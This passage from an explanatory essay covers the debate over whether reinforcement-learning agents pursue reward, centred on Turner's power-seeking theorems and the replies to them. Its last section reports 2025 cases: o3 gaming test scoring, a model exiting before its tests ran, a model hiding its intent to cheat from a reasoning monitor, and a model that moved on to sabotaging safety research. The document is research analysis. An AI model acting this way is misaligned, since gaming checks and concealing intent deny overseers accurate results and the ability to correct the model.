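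Turner later returned to the exchange with Ngo and withdrew his position. "Not listening to you about this point was a serious error," he wrote, adding that it had made his work much less impactful.

He still finds the theorems interesting as statements about an agent's *internal* utility function. Suppose an agent plans by imagining possible outcomes and giving each one a score. Swapping the scores of "off" and room A would change its plan, so the argument about retargetable procedures applies to it, whatever reward it received in training. This version doesn't require the agent to be optimal for its reward function, but it does require that training produce a planner of this kind and that we know something about which scores training tends to produce.

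Turner was harsher in a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. He wrote that the idea that agents maximise reward had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He also cited both of his papers on the subject as examples of irrelevant counting arguments.

A counting argument is an inference that training will probably produce a certain kind of agent because there are more possible agents of that kind. In an example from Turner's essay, a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function chosen at random from those that fit the 992 examples has a one in 19,999 chance of solving any given other problem (own calculation), so almost all of these functions get nearly all the other problems wrong. Yet the network learned to solve new problems, because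 training is much more likely to produce some functions than others.

In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said that one should count settings of the network's parameters, not functions. Turner agreed that this would be more appropriate, but said that nobody understands the parameter space well enough to do it.

This weakens the inference from "most reward functions" to "most trained agents", but the proofs of the power-seeking theorems remain valid. Thorstad's last objection concerned the same inference, and Krakovna and Kramar made that inference only by assuming that training selects uniformly among the goals that fit the training rewards.

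### Falling short of the reward and not pursuing it

Turner's change of mind involved two different doubts about optimal policies. One is that training falls short of the optimum. The other is that a trained agent may not be trying to get reward at all. An agent can give reason for either doubt without the other, as these examples show:

| | Acts in order to get reward | Acts for another reason |
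|---|---|---|
| Optimal in training | Works out that room A has the highest reward and enters it | Likes blue doors, and room A always has one |
| Far from optimal in training | Wants the highest reward but misjudges which room offers it | Likes red doors, and room C always has one |

Measuring an agent's return in training can settle only the first doubt, because the two agents in the top row are equally optimal until someone paints the doors.

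Turner set out the second doubt in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without completing its task than complete the task without getting the reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would be a reward optimizer if it preferred to receive the reward signal without eating any. He argued that training on a reward doesn't generally produce such agents.

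The two doubts are connected, because an agent that ignores an easy way to get more reward is not optimal. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent earns 0.5 per step by doing its task. It could instead spend ten unrewarded steps taking control of its reward signal and then receive 1 per step forever. Doing the task is worth 50 and taking control is worth 90.4, so an agent that keeps doing its task falls 40.4 short of the optimum (own calculation). If the MDP leaves out the second option, as most models do, the same agent may be exactly optimal. Whether the agent is optimal therefore depends on whether the model of the environment includes the machinery that produces the reward.

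### What a reward does to a network

Turner's argument starts with the equations that developers use. In policy gradient methods, which include PPO, the network gives a probability for each action. After an attempt, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

(return) × (gradient of ln π(a | s) with respect to θ)

for each action *a* that the agent took in a state *s*. This makes an action more likely if a high return followed it. Most current methods replace the return with an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's average choice in that state. At the fork, an agent that enters room A half the time and switches off half the time has an average value of 7.425. Entering A has an advantage of 0.225 and switching off has one of −0.225, so the update makes switching off less likely even though its reward is positive (own calculation).

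The update does not require the agent to know about the reward or want it. Turner described reward as a chisel that shapes the agent's thinking. An agent that likes blue doors and an agent that likes high rewards both enter room A, so the algorithm reinforces whatever led each of them there.

Turner also argued that an agent might never learn to pursue a higher reward if it never experiences one. In his example, an agent trained to look for raspberries, which give a reward of 1, faces a maze containing a blueberry with a reward of 100. If the agent never enters the maze, the blueberry has no effect on it. For a simple agent whose choice between the two berries depends on a single adjustable parameter, the expected update to that parameter is proportional to 99p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the blueberry. This expression equals 24.75 if p is one half, but only about 0.0001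 if p is one in a million (own calculation). He added that an intelligent agent might avoid the maze on purpose, because it could foresee that the blueberry would change its goals.

Jacob Cannell, a commenter on the essay, found this combination of abilities implausible because an agent that can predict how the blueberry would change it can also predict the reward of 100. He expected EfficientZero, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it, to go straight for the blueberry. Another commenter defended Turner, arguing that such agents also rely on learned value estimates, which may still favour raspberries. Cannell agreed that this can happen, but replied that these algorithms would not work at all if they avoided every newly discovered improvement.

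### Replies to Turner's two essays

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, gave the most substantial reply to the 2022 essay. He agreed that training won't find optimal policies and that trained policies probably aren't purely optimising anything. But he argued that if an agent understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever leads to reward will tend to score higher than a policy of trying to complete the task. He considered this a strong reason, though not proof, to expect training to favour the reward-seeking policy.

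Christiano also argued that the agent would not need to explore to learn this, because rewards are imperfect even in ordinary training. Suppose a grader accepts a plausible but wrong answer in 2 per cent of tasks. An agent that aims at the grader's approval can then score up to two percentage points higher than one that always gives the correct answer (own calculation). These opportunities are already in its training tasks, so it doesn't have to find a hidden maze. How strongly this favours the first agent depends on how often the reward is wrong and how hard it is for a network to learn to predict the grader.

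Turner replied that natural selection favoured reproductive fitness but didn't produce people who aim to maximise it, so selecting agents for something doesn't always produce agents that pursue it. Christiano thought that people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy descendants, and that more selection would strengthen it. Evolution proves that the inference from selection to goals can fail, but a single case can't show how often it does.

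Ngo suggested that much of the disagreement was about words. He distinguished the optimisation target of the learning *algorithm* from that of the *policy* it produces, and avoided talking about the target of "the agent", which could mean either. A reply called *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates Turner's claim in a similarly narrow form, saying that running a trained policy doesn't necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. It adds that developers do want to build systems that maximise a reward function, subject to some constraints. If they succeed, the optimum will become a better guide to how their systems behave, whatever motivates those systems.

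The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Turner's argument applies only to the narrow class of algorithms that learn a policy directly, without a model of the environment. He thinks systems that plan with such a model do optimise reward if they are intelligent enough, and he counts humans and current language models among them. Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if most of its ability comes from an explicit search for high reward, as in AIXI. But he says this isn't true of AlphaZero as a whole, and that his main lesson extends beyond the algorithms in his essay.

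The 2024 essay repeated the claim in an attack on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes reinforcement learning as typically creating a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. Quintin Pope supported Turner, noting that policy gradient methods date back to at least 1992. He thought the more important distinction was between online learning, where the agent gathers its own experience, and offline learning from a fixed set of records. Offline learners can be surprisingly robust to wrong rewards, because they treat untested actions pessimistically and stay close to the recorded behaviour. Another commenter replied that this safety comes from not trying anything new, but developers want systems that try new things. The commenter also pointed out that Bostrom had described algorithms that learn to evaluate states, which fit his claim better than policy gradients do.

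Lawrence Chan, another AI safety researcher, identified two mistakes in the older arguments. One is to assume that a policy selected for a high score must itself choose actions by considering the score. The other is to treat the output of an optimisation process as the solution to the optimisation problem. An agent that takes control of its reward signal may well get more reward than one that does its task, and the optimal policy would get at least as much. But it doesn't follow that training will produce a policy that gets that much reward. On Kakade and Langford's row of 50 states, for example, a learner that explores at random would almost never find the solution.

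Chan thought that earlier researchers had reasons for studying optimal agents and had not simply overlooked how the algorithms work. They did so partly to clarify basic concepts, and partly because they expected future AI to be more like an optimal agent than like the weak systems of the time. The most impressive systems of the mid-2010s also contained a component that searched for actions with a high estimated value. Chan still considers it useful at times to reason about optimal policies. He also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that, because a policy gradient only makes rewarded actions more likely, it can never produce an intelligent agent that pursues goals.

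### Models that pursue their score

In 2025, AI developers and evaluators published evidence on how language models trained by reinforcement learning behave on the tests that grade them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it searched the running test software for the correct answer the software had already calculated, and returned that. It also interfered with how the test measured time.

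METR found that o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30 per cent) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks but usually not in the software tasks. When METR asked, the model answered that such behaviour was not what the user wanted.

These results support Turner's old argument that a capable agent will find improvements that people can see, at least when the improvement is readily available. They are harder to reconcile with his later claim. In these attempts, o3 chose a high score over completing the task, much like the agent that wants the reward without the pizza. But it didn't do so reliably, and METR's score was not the reward used to train the model. Training may have taught o3 a more general habit of making tests pass, without making it seek reward itself.

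Turner distinguishes an agent that exploits a flaw because training directly rewarded it for doing so from one that decides on its own to seek reward. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI observed the first kind in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025). While they were training a model on programming tasks, it discovered that it could end a program before the tests had run and the grader would count this as success. Training rewarded this trick, and it became widespread. The model often stated its intention in its written reasoning.

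Analysis of the optimal policy would have predicted this result, since a trick that earns full marks with little effort is optimal for that grader. The model also found the trick without help, which weakens the argument that agents won't learn to exploit a reward because they never try exploiting it. Turner's description fits how it happened, because the trick became more common when the algorithm reinforced it.

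A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide to its motives. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for expressing an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating at a significant rate.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic on what goals such models learn. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other settings, for example by attempting to sabotage AI safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour elsewhere largely disappeared.

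The grader rewarded the same tricks in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. This supports Turner's view that what an agent learns depends on more than which behaviour earns the highest reward. It also supports Ngo's point that the goals an agent acquires may differ from the reward function, since a theorem about optimal policies for the programming tasks would not distinguish the two models.
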